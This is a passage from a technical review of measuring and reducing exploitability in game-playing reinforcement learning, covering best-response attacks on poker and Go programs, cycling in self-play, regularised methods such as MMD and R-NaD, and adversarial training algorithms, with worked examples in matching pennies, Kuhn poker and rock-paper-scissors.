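Waiting helped because the attacker is greedy and bets heavily as soon as the odds favour it, even when it could do better by seeing more cards first. Against a program that always calls, for example, the best response waits for the last card and then goes all-in with the better hand, winning about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won 34 when it could bet from the start and 49 when it had to wait for the third round. Slumbot's results also show that extra options can hurt an imperfect attacker, whereas an exact best response could never do worse with 56 bet sizes than with two of them.

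The last column shows an attack failing against an exploitable policy. The attacker lost 536 per hand when limited to the bets the experimental program was designed to handle, whereas a full best response with the same options would have won 90. With other bet sizes available, the attacker won 2,403, because the program had to treat each unfamiliar bet as a familiar one. A tester who tried only the first set of options would have missed a weakness that loses more than three times as much as folding every hand.

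### Learning the attack

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb for the rest of the hand, and that rule is specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that learns how good each situation is for the attacker. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by playing out many possible continuations. At each of the attacker's turns, it works as follows:

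1. Use Bayes' rule and the victim's policy to compute the probability of every hidden state, and draw one at random.
2. Play forward from that state. At the victim's turns, draw an action from the victim's policy. At the attacker's turns, favour moves that have done well so far, moves that the network recommends and moves that the search has seldom tried.
3. On reaching a situation that is new to the search, stop and use the network's estimate of its value. If the game has ended, use the actual result.
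4. Update the statistics for the information sets along the way and start again with a new hidden state.
5. After a set number of these simulations, choose a move according to how often the search tried each one.

After the game, training adjusts the network so that its values better predict the final results and its recommendations better match the search's choices. The attacker therefore improves over many games, but this takes a lot of computing power, with each experiment using about 130 of Google's specialised AI chips.

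Timbers and colleagues first tested the method where they knew the right answer, or a close bound on it. Against victims that moved at random, it won at least 90% of what a best response would win. Against rough equilibrium policies in seven small games, it recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact NashConv. Its weakest result in these tests was 77%, against a no-limit hold'em program that always raises. The true share may be higher, because they had only an upper bound for comparison.

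The method was more limited against stronger victims. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. This is more than local best response won without the waiting rule, but less than a third of the 4,020 that Lisý and Bowling obtained with it. If the reconstruction is faithful, the learned attacker missed most of the weakness. However, the learned attacker is more general, because it doesn't need anyone to discover a trick such as waiting for the third round.

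In Go, the victims were two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by self-play and searches before each move. The attacker won about 20% of its games against one version and 40% against the other. Timbers and colleagues then tried a curriculum, in which the victim was limited to one simulation per move at first, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800. The attacker's win rate rose to around 90% against the same full-strength victims, so the earlier figures had badly understated their exploitability. Timbers and colleagues use the gap between 20% and 40% to argue that one version is less exploitable than the other, even though it won only 23% of their direct games. That argument is weak because both estimates were far too low. The gap might only reflect which version was easier for an untrained attacker to start learning against.

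### A fixed attack budget

In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) use a protocol that needs only standard tools and is simple enough for other researchers to copy. They study a method that trains policies inside a learned model of the game. They compute exact NashConv for three games, but 5×5 Battleship and 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, are too large for an exact calculation.

For these two games, they freeze the trained policies and train ten PPO attackers for each seat, each with a different random seed. Every attacker gets 3,000 gradient steps, a tenth of what the longest-trained policies received. They measure each attacker's average result over 100,000 games, take the best average for each seat, and add the two. They argue that this short training is enough because beating a fixed opponent is much easier than finding an equilibrium.

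Taking the strongest attacker instead of averaging over all ten raised the estimate from 0.093 to 0.168 for the method's best policies in Goofspiel. Choosing the highest of ten noisy results inflates the estimate slightly by chance, but with 100,000 games per attacker and payoffs between −1 and 1, this effect would be about 0.01 at most. Nearly all of the difference therefore reflects real variation between attackers.

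The protocol also includes a check for failed searches. Each victim trained alongside a partner policy in the other seat. If the trained attacker does worse against the victim than this partner does, the search fell short, because a better attacker was already available. Holeček and Lisý mark such results. None of their main estimates failed the check, but one did when they averaged over the ten attackers.

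The check is weak, because an attacker can pass it and still underestimate exploitability. In the Kuhn poker example, the king-only policy's partner wins 1/18 per hand if it plays the equilibrium. The attacker that never bets wins nothing, so it fails. The attacker that bluffs with every jack passes, although its estimate is a fifth too low. In a large game, an attacker could pass with an estimate that is too low by a much larger fraction.

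Holeček and Lisý warn that their figures are comparable only with others obtained on the same budget. Even then, the figures measure only how much attackers can win after 3,000 steps. If one victim has a small weakness that attackers find quickly and another has a large one that takes 10,000 steps to find, the protocol would rank the second as safer.

### Counting the attacker's training steps

This suggests measuring the difficulty of an attack directly. A tester sets a target, such as winning half the games, and counts the training steps (or games) that an attacker needs to reach it. Timbers and colleagues show why this is useful with two victims in Leduc hold'em. One always folds and has an exploitability of 1, and the other is a rough equilibrium policy with an exploitability of 1.01. Although the two look about equally weak by the usual measure, the attacker took longer to learn to exploit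 the second. Almost any bet works against a player who always folds, but exploiting the second policy requires learning different replies for different situations.

The number of games an attack takes is most informative when real attackers have limited access to the victim. If an attack takes 20 million games and the victim's owner would notice after a thousand, the weakness may matter little. The number can also distinguish between two victims that both lose almost every game to a fully trained attacker.

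The number of steps used to train a successful attacker is an upper bound on the minimum effort an attack needs. If an attacker succeeds after a million steps, a million are enough, but another learning algorithm, a better starting point or a curriculum might need far fewer. The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, so both measures make the victim look safer than it is. The step count also covers only finding the attack the first time, since anyone who obtains a copy of the finished attacker can use it without training.

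Failed runs also affect how many steps an attack is expected to take. If one attacker in ten reaches the target after a million steps and the other nine never do, the expected number of steps per successful attack is much higher than a million. Reporting only the successful run, or averaging over the successes, would hide this.

### What makes an estimate credible

An estimate is a valid lower bound only if the attacker plays by the rules, sees only what a player in its seat would see, and faces the victim exactly as people will use it. Attacking AlphaZero's network without its search, for example, would measure a different policy. The attacker may know the victim's action probabilities, as both local best response and ISMCTS-BR do, because exploitability is defined against an opponent who knows the whole policy. The attacker should be scored on games that were not used to train or select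 it, and on enough of them to keep the margin of error small. If these conditions hold, one successful attack is enough to establish a weakness.

A claim that a policy is hard to exploit needs much more support. Researchers should first show that the same attack comes close to the exact best-response value in a game where they can compute it. The victims in this test should preferably come from the same kind of training, since success against random or always-calling opponents is weak evidence that the attack works against strong ones. Rudolph and colleagues' tools now allow this test in games with millions of information sets. Researchers should then run several attackers with different seeds and, ideally, different methods, and report the strongest result along with the full budget. They should also check whether a larger budget or an easier starting point raises the estimate, as the curriculum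 did in Go.

Comparisons between victims can be misleading if one of them trained against attackers similar to those in the test, because it may have learned to beat that type of attacker and little else. Each victim should therefore face new attackers trained against its final policy, with the same budget and tuning effort for every victim.

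## Why training can leave a policy exploitable

Self-play can leave a policy exploitable for several reasons. Two policies that learn against each other may circle around an equilibrium without settling there. The learning algorithm may only produce deterministic policies. The training games may never reach the situations in which the policy is weak. Or the policy may get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers its result although a larger change would raise it. Most specialised algorithms for zero-sum games are meant to stop cycling and do little about the other causes.

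### Causes other than cycling

As Rudolph and colleagues note, some methods that choose actions by their estimated values can't express a randomised policy, so training can't make them safe in rock-paper-scissors. Deterministic policies are also exploitable in Kuhn poker, though less so. The safest of player 1's 64 deterministic policies, such as always checking and then calling only with the king, lose 1/6 of a chip per hand in the worst case. Since the game's value to player 1 is −1/18, a learner limited to deterministic policies has an exploitability of at least 1/9 in that role.

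Policy gradient methods can learn randomised policies, but they learn only from situations that come up in training. If player 1's training partner never bets after a check, player 1 gets no practice at answering such a bet. Its response then depends on the network's starting parameters and on what it learned in similar situations. A new opponent can exploit a poor response by betting after every check. Lack of practice does no harm in situations that player 1's own moves always avoid. For example, a policy that always bets with the king never has to answer a bet after checking with it.

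Unvisited situations are a bigger problem in long games. In games like StarCraft, players must carry out long, precise sequences of actions before they reach an interesting strategic choice (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*). Lanier and colleagues therefore begin some training games from positions that skilled players have reached. In games with hidden information, this can bias the learned policy. For instance, if the stored positions contain more strong hands than normal play would produce, a policy may learn to fold too often. To address this, they add a flag to the network's input that marks which kind of start each game had, and evaluate the policy with the flag set to a normal start.

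A local optimum can occur in a single hand of Kuhn poker. Suppose the opponent bets after every check and folds to every bet, which is the best response to the king-only policy. Let b be the probability that player 1 checks the king, and c the probability that player 1 then calls. Betting wins 1, checking and calling wins 2, and checking and folding loses 1, so the average result with the king is

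(1 − b) + b × [2c − (1 − c)] = 1 − 2b + 3bc.

The king-only policy has b = c = 0 and wins 1. Raising b alone lowers the result, and raising c alone changes nothing, because player 1 never checks the king. Gradient steps therefore leave both at zero, although b = c = 1 would win 2. If training makes the policy check the king occasionally, calling improves the result and c rises. Once c passes 2/3, checking is better than betting and b rises too. Many training methods produce these occasional checks with an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out.

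### Cycling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Let x be twice player 1's probability of heads, minus 1, so that x is 1 for always heads, −1 for always tails and 0 for an even mix. Define y in the same way for player 2. Player 1's average result is then

V = xy,

which player 1 tries to maximise and player 2 to minimise. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, and the game value is 0. Player 2's best response to x wins |x| on average, so the exploitability of x is |x|.

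V increases with x at a rate of y, and with y at a rate of x. If both players take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same time, then

new x = x + 0.1y

new y = y − 0.1x.

When we square these and add them, the cross terms cancel, leaving

(new x)² + (new y)² = 1.01 × (x² + y²).

Every step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01, so the distance doubles in about 139 steps. The pair also circles the equilibrium once every 63 steps. If player 2 favours heads, player 1 shifts towards heads to match. Player 2 then shifts towards tails, player 1 follows, and the cycle repeats.

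When training starts at x = 0.1 and y = 0, close to equilibrium, player 1's policy becomes deterministic after about 470 steps. The limits of −1 and 1 then stop the spiral from growing, but the policies keep circling. Player 1's exploitability swings between 0 and 1 and averages about 0.65, so the quality of the final policy depends on when training stops. Smaller steps don't solve the problem, because a step of size s multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + s², which is always more than 1.

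The spiral stops if the players take turns, so that player 2 responds to the new x instead of the old one. The quantity x² + y² + 0.1xy then stays exactly constant, so the pair (x, y) follows a slightly stretched circle. Its distance from equilibrium varies by only about 5%, but on average it never gets any closer. Letting one player learn much faster than the other (timescale separation) also changes the path.

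Repeated best responses are worse than small steps. In matching pennies, if player 1 always shows heads, player 2's best response is always tails. Player 1 then switches to tails, player 2 to heads, and player 1 back to heads. Exploitability stays at 1, but a log of recent results would look like steady progress because each new policy beats the opponent's current one.

Training with neural networks is messier than this example but has the same problem. Rudolph and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that policy gradient learners in self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically. *BluffJAX* (2026), which describes a set of games for testing such learners, adds that self-play makes cycling worse because the policies learn from data they generate themselves.

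### Why the average can converge

The average policy can approach equilibrium while the current one keeps circling. With alternating steps, new y = y − 0.1 × (new x), so each value of x equals ten times the drop in y at that step. Over T steps the intermediate values of y cancel:

average x = 10 × (first y − last y) / T.

If training starts at x = 0.5 and y = 0, y stays within about 0.5 of zero, so the average of x after T steps is at most about 5/T. After 1,000 steps, the average policy therefore has an exploitability of at most about 0.005. This bound is an instance of the general link between regret and equilibrium. The final policy of the run, called the last iterate, can still have an exploitability of 0.5.

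A player can safely use the average policy by picking one past policy at random before each game and following it throughout. Averaging the action probabilities at each information set can produce the wrong policy when a player acts more than once. Suppose one Kuhn poker policy always checks the king and then calls a bet, while another always bets the king but would fold it if it ever faced a bet after checking. Neither ever folds a king in practice, but a policy that averages their probabilities checks the king half the time and, after checking, folds it to half of all bets.

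Storing every past network also takes a lot of memory. Keeping a moving average of the network's parameters takes less. Averaging parameters differs from averaging policies, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its parameters, and it comes with no guarantee. Even so, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) found in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that a moving average was consistently stronger than the latest parameters in a real-time strategy game.

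### Algorithms built on averages and mixtures

Fictitious play, introduced in 1951, computes a best response to the average of all the opponent's previous policies and then adds that response to the average. As the history grows, each new response changes the average less, which damps the jumps seen in matching pennies.

Double oracle keeps a population of policies and uses an equilibrium mixture of them instead of a plain average. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population starts with only rock, the best response is paper. Once paper is added, the equilibrium between the two is to play only paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three moves in the population, the equilibrium mixture plays each a third of the time, and no reply beats it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) adapts this method to large games by training each best response with reinforcement learning.

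Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) updates a policy without computing best responses. For every action at every information set, it keeps a running total of regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the current policy. It weights each position by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead there. The next policy plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. This drives average regret to zero across the whole game, so the average policy converges.

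Rudolph and colleagues ran several such algorithms for 512 iterations on games small enough to store policies as tables. Here are some of the exploitabilities, which, like the other figures below from trained policies, are NashConv divided by two unless noted otherwise:

| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
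| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

In the "abrupt" versions of these hidden-move board games, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. Discounted CFR is a variant of CFR that gives less weight to older regrets.

Neural networks make all three approaches harder. Fictitious play and double oracle need a new best response at every iteration, so each iteration becomes a full reinforcement learning problem. The simplest neural version of CFR learns from sampled games and gives rare ones very large weights, which makes the training signal noisy. A later method, ESCHER, removes those weights but has to collect data by choosing moves uniformly at random, and random play seldom reaches the positions that matter.

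### Steadying the last iterate

Regularisation takes another approach and makes the current policy itself settle down. It adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, often called the magnet. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, chooses the next policy at each information set by the rule

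πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of { E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ) }.

The first term averages q(A), the estimated value of action A, over actions drawn from π, so it favours actions that earn more. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. The second term therefore pulls the policy towards the magnet ρ, with strength α. If ρ is uniform, this works like an entropy bonus. The last term keeps the new policy close to the current policy πₜ, and a larger step size η allows bigger changes. For example, suppose two actions have equal value, the current policy plays them 90% and 10% of the time, the magnet is uniform, α is 1 and η is 0.1. The rule lowers the larger probability from 90% to about 88%.

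A simpler penalty shows why the pull stops the cycling. In matching pennies, take αx²/2 away from player 1's result and αy²/2 away from player 2's. Simultaneous steps of size 0.1 now multiply the squared distance from equilibrium by

(1 − 0.1α)² + 0.01.

At α = 0 this is 1.01, as before. At α = 0.1 it is 0.9901, so the distance halves in about 139 steps instead of doubling.

Matching pennies is an easy case because uniform play is already the equilibrium. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a variant in which player 1 wins 2 for matching tails, 1 for matching heads and nothing otherwise, so both players should show heads two thirds of the time. With the same penalty and α = 0.15, the policies settle with player 1 showing heads only 63% of the time, for an exploitability of 0.038. Halving α lowers this to 0.018, but the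 policies then take 148 steps instead of 57 to close half the remaining distance. More generally, Holeček and Lisý note that MMD with a fixed magnet converges only to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but still sometimes choose worse ones, so some exploitability remains.

There are two ways to remove the remainder, either by weakening the pull over time or by moving the magnet. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) moves the magnet. It changes player 1's reward r to

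r − α log[π₁(a₁) / ρ₁(a₁)] + α log[π₂(a₂) / ρ₂(a₂)],

where a₁ and a₂ are the players' actions. Player 1 pays for straying from its reference policy and gains when player 2 strays. Player 2's reward is the exact opposite, so the game stays zero-sum. Once the policies settle, R-NaD makes them the new references and starts again. In the variant of matching pennies, with the squared penalty and α = 0.15, the first two resets lower player 1's exploitability from 0.038 to 0.007 and then 0.003.

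The proofs for these methods don't cover everything people do in practice. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy gradient method in self-play approaches a regularised equilibrium in games with hidden information. The proof applies to the best policy visited during training, which may not be the last one. There is no general convergence theorem for PPO with neural networks.

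Regularised methods have nevertheless produced the strongest programs for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and about 10⁵³⁵ states. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash, which uses R-NaD, reached third place on the Gravon game server. Its successor, Ataraxos, became the first superhuman Stratego program. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that Ataraxos uses strong regularisation and large updates early in training and reduces both later, at a total cost of a few thousand dollars.

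### Whether special algorithms are necessary

Researchers had good reasons to turn to algorithms based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR. Theory predicts that plain self-play will cycle, and PPO usually did poorly when papers included it as a baseline.

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the baselines were badly tuned. They observed that PPO already does the three things in the MMD rule: it raises expected reward, limits the size of each update and can include an entropy bonus. But popular software libraries set the weight of that bonus between 0 and 0.01, while the best values, averaged over their experiments, were between 0.05 and 0.2. This explains much of the disagreement. Self-play often does fail with standard settings, but it works with a larger entropy bonus, which is a form of the regularisation that game theorists recommend.

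Their experiment compared seven algorithms on five games. Three were generic policy gradient methods: PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG). PPG is a relative of PPO that trains its value estimates in a separate phase. The other four were R-NaD, ESCHER, PSRO and neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which trains one network to approximate a best response and another to imitate its average past behaviour. For each algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, which took 5,250 runs. They then reran the best five combinations in each case with ten new seeds, which took another 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because the settings that score best in a large search may have done so by luck. All 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps and used networks of the same size.

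None of the four specialised methods outperformed the generic ones, which were about equally good. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Direct matches between selected policies had similar results. PPO beat NFSP by 0.09 to 0.28 per game and PSRO by 0.28 to 0.49, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1.

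All of the neural methods, including the generic ones, remained quite exploitable in at least some games. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their MMD code against earlier results, they measured approximate exploitabilities of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. Discounted CFR, which stores the whole policy in a table, reached 0.0004 and 0.001. The experiment is therefore evidence about which neural method to use when a table is impossible.

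The researchers do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games are quite similar, and they tested only one algorithm from each specialised family, including the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. Other settings might have helped the losing methods. Longer training might have helped too, because preliminary tests suggested that every algorithm was still improving after 10 million steps. When the researchers gave PSRO more training for each best response, but the same total amount of training, its results got worse.

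The tuning procedure is also hard to copy in larger games, because the researchers chose settings by the exact exploitability of the resulting policies, which can't be computed for no-limit hold'em or StarCraft. All seven algorithms were tuned this way, so the comparison is fair, but a developer who tunes PPO by its win rate may not find settings that make it equally hard to exploit.

### What later work adds

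Later papers qualify this result more than they dispute it. Lanier and colleagues object that the benchmark games require little or no exploration. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when most possible behaviour is useless. In its "control" games, a player must walk across a small grid to a square that stands for the chosen action. The player has exactly enough steps to get there, and forfeits if it doesn't reach an action square in time.

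They compared PPO with a uniform magnet, under two schedules for weakening the pull, against PPO with a magnet that follows a moving average of the network's own parameters. They report the exploitability of both the final policy and the magnet:

| Game | Uniform, linear schedule | Uniform, power-law schedule | Moving magnet, final policy | Moving magnet, magnet itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
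| Kuhn poker, control version | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Goofspiel, control version | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

The penalty for forfeiting is larger than any ordinary loss, so the figures are comparable only within a row. *BluffJAX* reports an exploitability of 0.458 for uniformly random play in ordinary Kuhn poker. Tuned PPO's exploitability is about 95% lower but still above zero, even though the game has only twelve information sets and Maidment and colleagues tried 700 combinations of settings for each method.

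A fixed, uniform magnet fails in the control version of rock-paper-scissors. Early in training, it pulls the policy towards every possible walk, and most walks end in a forfeit. By the time the pull is weak enough for the policy to stop forfeiting, it is also too weak to keep the policy trying all three moves, so the policy settles close to a single move. A moving magnet stops pulling towards forfeits once the policy avoids them, so its strength can stay constant, and the policy keeps cycling near the equilibrium. These results support better regularisation, but they don't strengthen the case for NFSP or PSRO, which Maidment and colleagues didn't test.

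Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, identify a further obstacle, which is noise in PPO's estimates of an action's value. These estimates depend partly on what happened later in the same game. In matching pennies at equilibrium, showing heads is worth 0 on average, but each sampled game gives +1 or −1, depending on the other player's random choice. In one-player problems this noise tends to fade as the policy becomes more certain, but it persists at an equilibrium that requires randomising. Fan and Farina average over the possible later actions instead of relying on the sampled one. On three mid-sized games of the kind Rudolph and colleagues used, this lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned PPO, MMD and PPG, and took about 5% more computation.

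Evidence from bigger games is harder to interpret. Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io agent with plain policy gradient self-play, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, but those players may have been far from a best response. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which PPO attackers trained against frozen policies in the fighting game Street Fighter. A policy trained with single-player PPO lost 99% of its games to its attacker. Policies from two-player training methods were mostly harder to exploit, but each still lost more than half its games to an attacker.

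## Adversarial training with a faster-learning attacker

Adversarial training lowers exploitability by improving a policy against the opponent that beats it most badly. In self-play, each policy improves against whatever its partner happens to be doing at the time. In adversarial training, the victim instead maximises

φ(π₁) = min over π₂ of V(π₁, π₂),

which is its average result against a best response. Its exploitability is v − φ(π₁), so raising φ lowers exploitability by the same amount.

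### Why the gradient against a best response works

A gradient method uses the rate at which φ changes as the victim's probabilities change. Changing the victim can also change the attacker's best response, which can complicate the calculation. But if one deterministic response is strictly better for the attacker than all the others, it remains the best response after any small enough change in the victim. For such changes, φ is the victim's result against that one response, so the victim can treat the attacker as fixed and take an ordinary policy gradient step.

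When several replies tie, φ has a kink and no single gradient. Lockhart and colleagues prove that the gradient against any one of the tied replies is a "generalised gradient" of φ, a standard substitute that can be any of the slopes around the kink or any value between them.

Both cases occur in matching pennies. With player 1 as the victim and V = xy, the worst-case result is φ(x) = −|x|. At x = 0.5 the victim favours heads, so the attacker's best response is to always play tails (y = −1). The slope of V in x is then −1, the same as the slope of φ. At x = 0 every reply is a best response, so the slope of V in x can be anything from −1 to 1.

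The attacker has to keep adapting. If it keeps showing only tails, the slope stays at −1 and pushes the victim past zero to x = −1, where the victim also always shows tails. The victim then beats this attacker every time, but its exploitability has risen from 0.5 to 1. Liu and colleagues cite this kind of overfitting as a reason not to simply retrain a victim against one successful attacker.

The attacker also has to be strong. In Kuhn poker, the king-only policy is already a best response to an opponent who never bets and always calls, so training against that opponent would leave the policy unchanged and its exploitability at 5/18. A stronger player 2 bets after every check and calls a bet only with the king, which is a best response to the king-only policy. Against this opponent, player 1 would gain 1/6 of a chip per hand for each unit of probability moved to betting the jack, and 1/3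 for each unit moved to calling with the queen. The gradient therefore moves player 1's policy toward bluffing and calling with some queens, the two things it lacks.

The gradient can be misleading when several best responses tie. Under the king-only policy, player 1 bets only with the king, so player 2 never faces a bet while holding it, and a best response can include folding the king to a bet. Against that response, bluffing with the jack appears to gain 2/3 of a chip instead of 1/6. The extra gain disappears as soon as player 1 starts bluffing, because player 2 then does better by calling with the king. A method that follows these gradients therefore needs small steps.

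### Exploitability descent

Lockhart and colleagues built an algorithm on this gradient in 2019 and called it exploitability descent. It trains both players, and each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute a best response to each player's current policy.
2. At every information set, work out how much each action would earn against that best response.
3. Shift probability towards the better actions, and adjust the result so that the probabilities are valid.

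Exploitability descent uses each best response to improve the current policy and then discards that response, whereas fictitious play averages the best responses. Exploitability descent therefore doesn't need to store old networks or compute an average policy.

A regret argument explains why this can work. An optimal policy earns at least v against every opponent, so the best single policy for the whole run would have averaged at least v. At each iteration the victim earned φ, which is v minus its exploitability at the time. Its average regret is therefore at least as large as the average exploitability of the policies it used. An update rule that drives average regret to zero against any sequence of opponents also drives this average exploitability to zero. Most of the individual policies must then have low exploitability, whereas low regret in ordinary self-play guarantees this only for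 the mixture of all past policies. The trainer can also pick the least exploitable policy, because each iteration already computes the victim's result against a best response.

Lockhart and colleagues prove their guarantee for this policy, the safest of the run. The proof covers games with hidden information, but it requires the policy to be a table of probabilities and the update to use counterfactual values, as CFR does. A counterfactual value weights an action's result only by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to the information set, while the ordinary gradient also includes the player's own probability of going there.

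The difference matters at the local optimum in Kuhn poker where player 1 never checks the king and would fold it to a bet if it did. The ordinary gradient leaves the policy there. Updates that use counterfactual values still raise the probability of calling with the king, which eventually makes checking it worthwhile.

Lockhart and colleagues originally claimed that ordinary action values also lead to an equilibrium. They withdrew the claim because a bound they had relied on includes an error term that doesn't shrink with more training.

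Even the remaining guarantee is loose. For player 1 in Kuhn poker, who has six information sets with two actions at each and payoffs between −2 and 2, it limits the exploitability of the best policy after T iterations to about 198/√T. Reducing this bound to 0.01 would take almost 400 million iterations.

The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but Lockhart and colleagues also tested exploitability descent with them. In Leduc hold'em, their network reached an exploitability of 0.08 after 100,000 iterations, while neural fictitious self-play had needed about a million. The comparison gives exploitability descent an advantage because it used exact best responses and evaluated every information set at each iteration, while neural fictitious self-play had to learn its best responses from sampled games.

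### Liu and colleagues' two algorithms

Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to Markov games and harden only the victim. Their first algorithm relies on a min oracle, a procedure that returns an exact best response:

1. Start with a random victim policy.
2. Use the min oracle to find the attacker's best response to the current victim.
3. Take one gradient step that raises the victim's result against this attacker. If the new probabilities aren't valid, replace them with the nearest valid ones.
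4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Return one of the victim policies from the run, drawn at random with probability proportional to the learning rate at that point. With a constant learning rate, all of them are equally likely.

In a large game, step 2 would require a complete reinforcement learning run for every single update of the victim. The second algorithm avoids this by letting the attacker learn much faster than the victim:

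1. Start with random policies for both players, and give the attacker a much larger learning rate.
2. Take one gradient step that lowers the victim's result by changing the attacker's policy.
3. Take one gradient step that raises the victim's result by changing the victim's policy. Like step 2, this uses the two policies as they stood at the start of the iteration.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return a random victim policy as before.

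The victim's policy barely changes while the attacker learns, so the attacker has time to get close to a best response and stay there. Any policy gradient method, including PPO, can compute the updates. Both algorithms also work with an attack budget, under which the original opponent policy chooses some of the attacker's actions.

Neither algorithm tries to find a full equilibrium, in which the attacker's policy would also be safe. Liu and colleagues need only the victim's policy to be safe.

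### Both algorithms in matching pennies

With a min oracle, the victim in matching pennies moves directly toward the equilibrium at x = 0. Suppose it starts at x = 0.55 and takes steps of 0.1. The attacker always plays tails, and x falls to 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 and then −0.05. The best response is now to always play heads, which moves x back to 0.05, and x alternates between these two values from then on. From any starting point, the victim ends up within one step size of the equilibrium.

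For the second algorithm, let the attacker take steps of 0.1 and the victim steps of 0.001:

new y = y − 0.1x

new x = x + 0.001y.

The quantity 0.1x² + 0.001y² grows by a factor of only 1.0001 per step. When x is 0, it is at most 0.001, because y stays between −1 and 1. So when y is 0, x² is at most about 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, which keeps x between about −0.1 and 0.1. In general, the victim swings by about the square root of the ratio of the slow learning rate to the fast one.

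If training starts at x = 0.5 and y = 0, the attacker reaches always tails within about 20 steps, and the victim needs about 500 to reach zero. After that, both policies keep cycling, with a period of about 630 steps. Here is how exploitable the two players remain under each method:

| Training method | Victim's exploitability | Attacker's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Both take steps of 0.1 | 0 to 1, average 0.65 | 0 to 1, average 0.65 |
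| Min oracle, victim takes steps of 0.1 | at most 0.1 | 1 |
| Attacker takes steps of 0.1, victim 0.001 | 0 to 0.1, average 0.06 | 0 to 1, average 0.64 |

Timescale separation protects only the slower learner. If the victim had the larger learning rate, it would swing between always playing heads and always playing tails while the attacker stayed close to an even mix. Cutting the victim's swing from 0.1 to 0.01 requires a ratio of victim to attacker learning rates of 1 to 10,000, so if the attacker's rate stays the same, the victim must learn a hundred times more slowly.

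### Five update rules in rock-paper-scissors

Liu and colleagues compared five update rules in rock-paper-scissors, tracking the exploitability of one player's current policy. In two rules, both players take gradient steps, either at the same time or in turn. In another two, both players switch to best responses, either at the same time or in turn. In the fifth, the min-oracle algorithm, one player takes a gradient step and the other plays a best response, and this was the only rule that got close to zero exploitability.

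Repeated best responses fail for the same reason as in matching pennies: they are deterministic, so their exploitability stays at 1. (The appendix defines the first player's best response as the one that minimises its own payoff, which is presumably a misprint. It makes no difference to this explanation.)

The comparison covers only current policies, which favours the min oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, the average of the policies from a run of small gradient steps also approaches the equilibrium. The comparison provides no direct evidence for the algorithm with two learning rates, because that algorithm isn't among the five rules.

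A min oracle doesn't eliminate cycling either. Suppose the victim plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The best response is paper, which beats rock and loses to scissors, so a step of 0.1 moves probability from rock to scissors, giving 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The best response is now rock, and the next step gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The best response to that is scissors, and a third step returns the victim to its original probabilities. Its exploitability is 0.1 throughout, and only smaller steps reduce it further.

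### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that, for any δ > 0, both algorithms bring the average exploitability of the victim policies in a run to at most δ after enough iterations. The number of iterations needed grows only polynomially with 1/δ, the numbers of states and actions, and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It also depends on a mismatch coefficient, which measures how hard it is to reach the important states.

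The theorem assumes a Markov game with finitely many states and actions, in which both players see the whole state. Each policy must be a table with a separate probability for every action in every state, and the gradients must be exact. Liu and colleagues say the result extends to gradients estimated from sampled games.

Some such conditions are unavoidable. For general functions of two players' parameters, finding even a local equilibrium is computationally hard. Markov games are more tractable because of a property called gradient domination. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, give the one-player version:

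best possible result − current result ≤ C/(1 − γ) × G.

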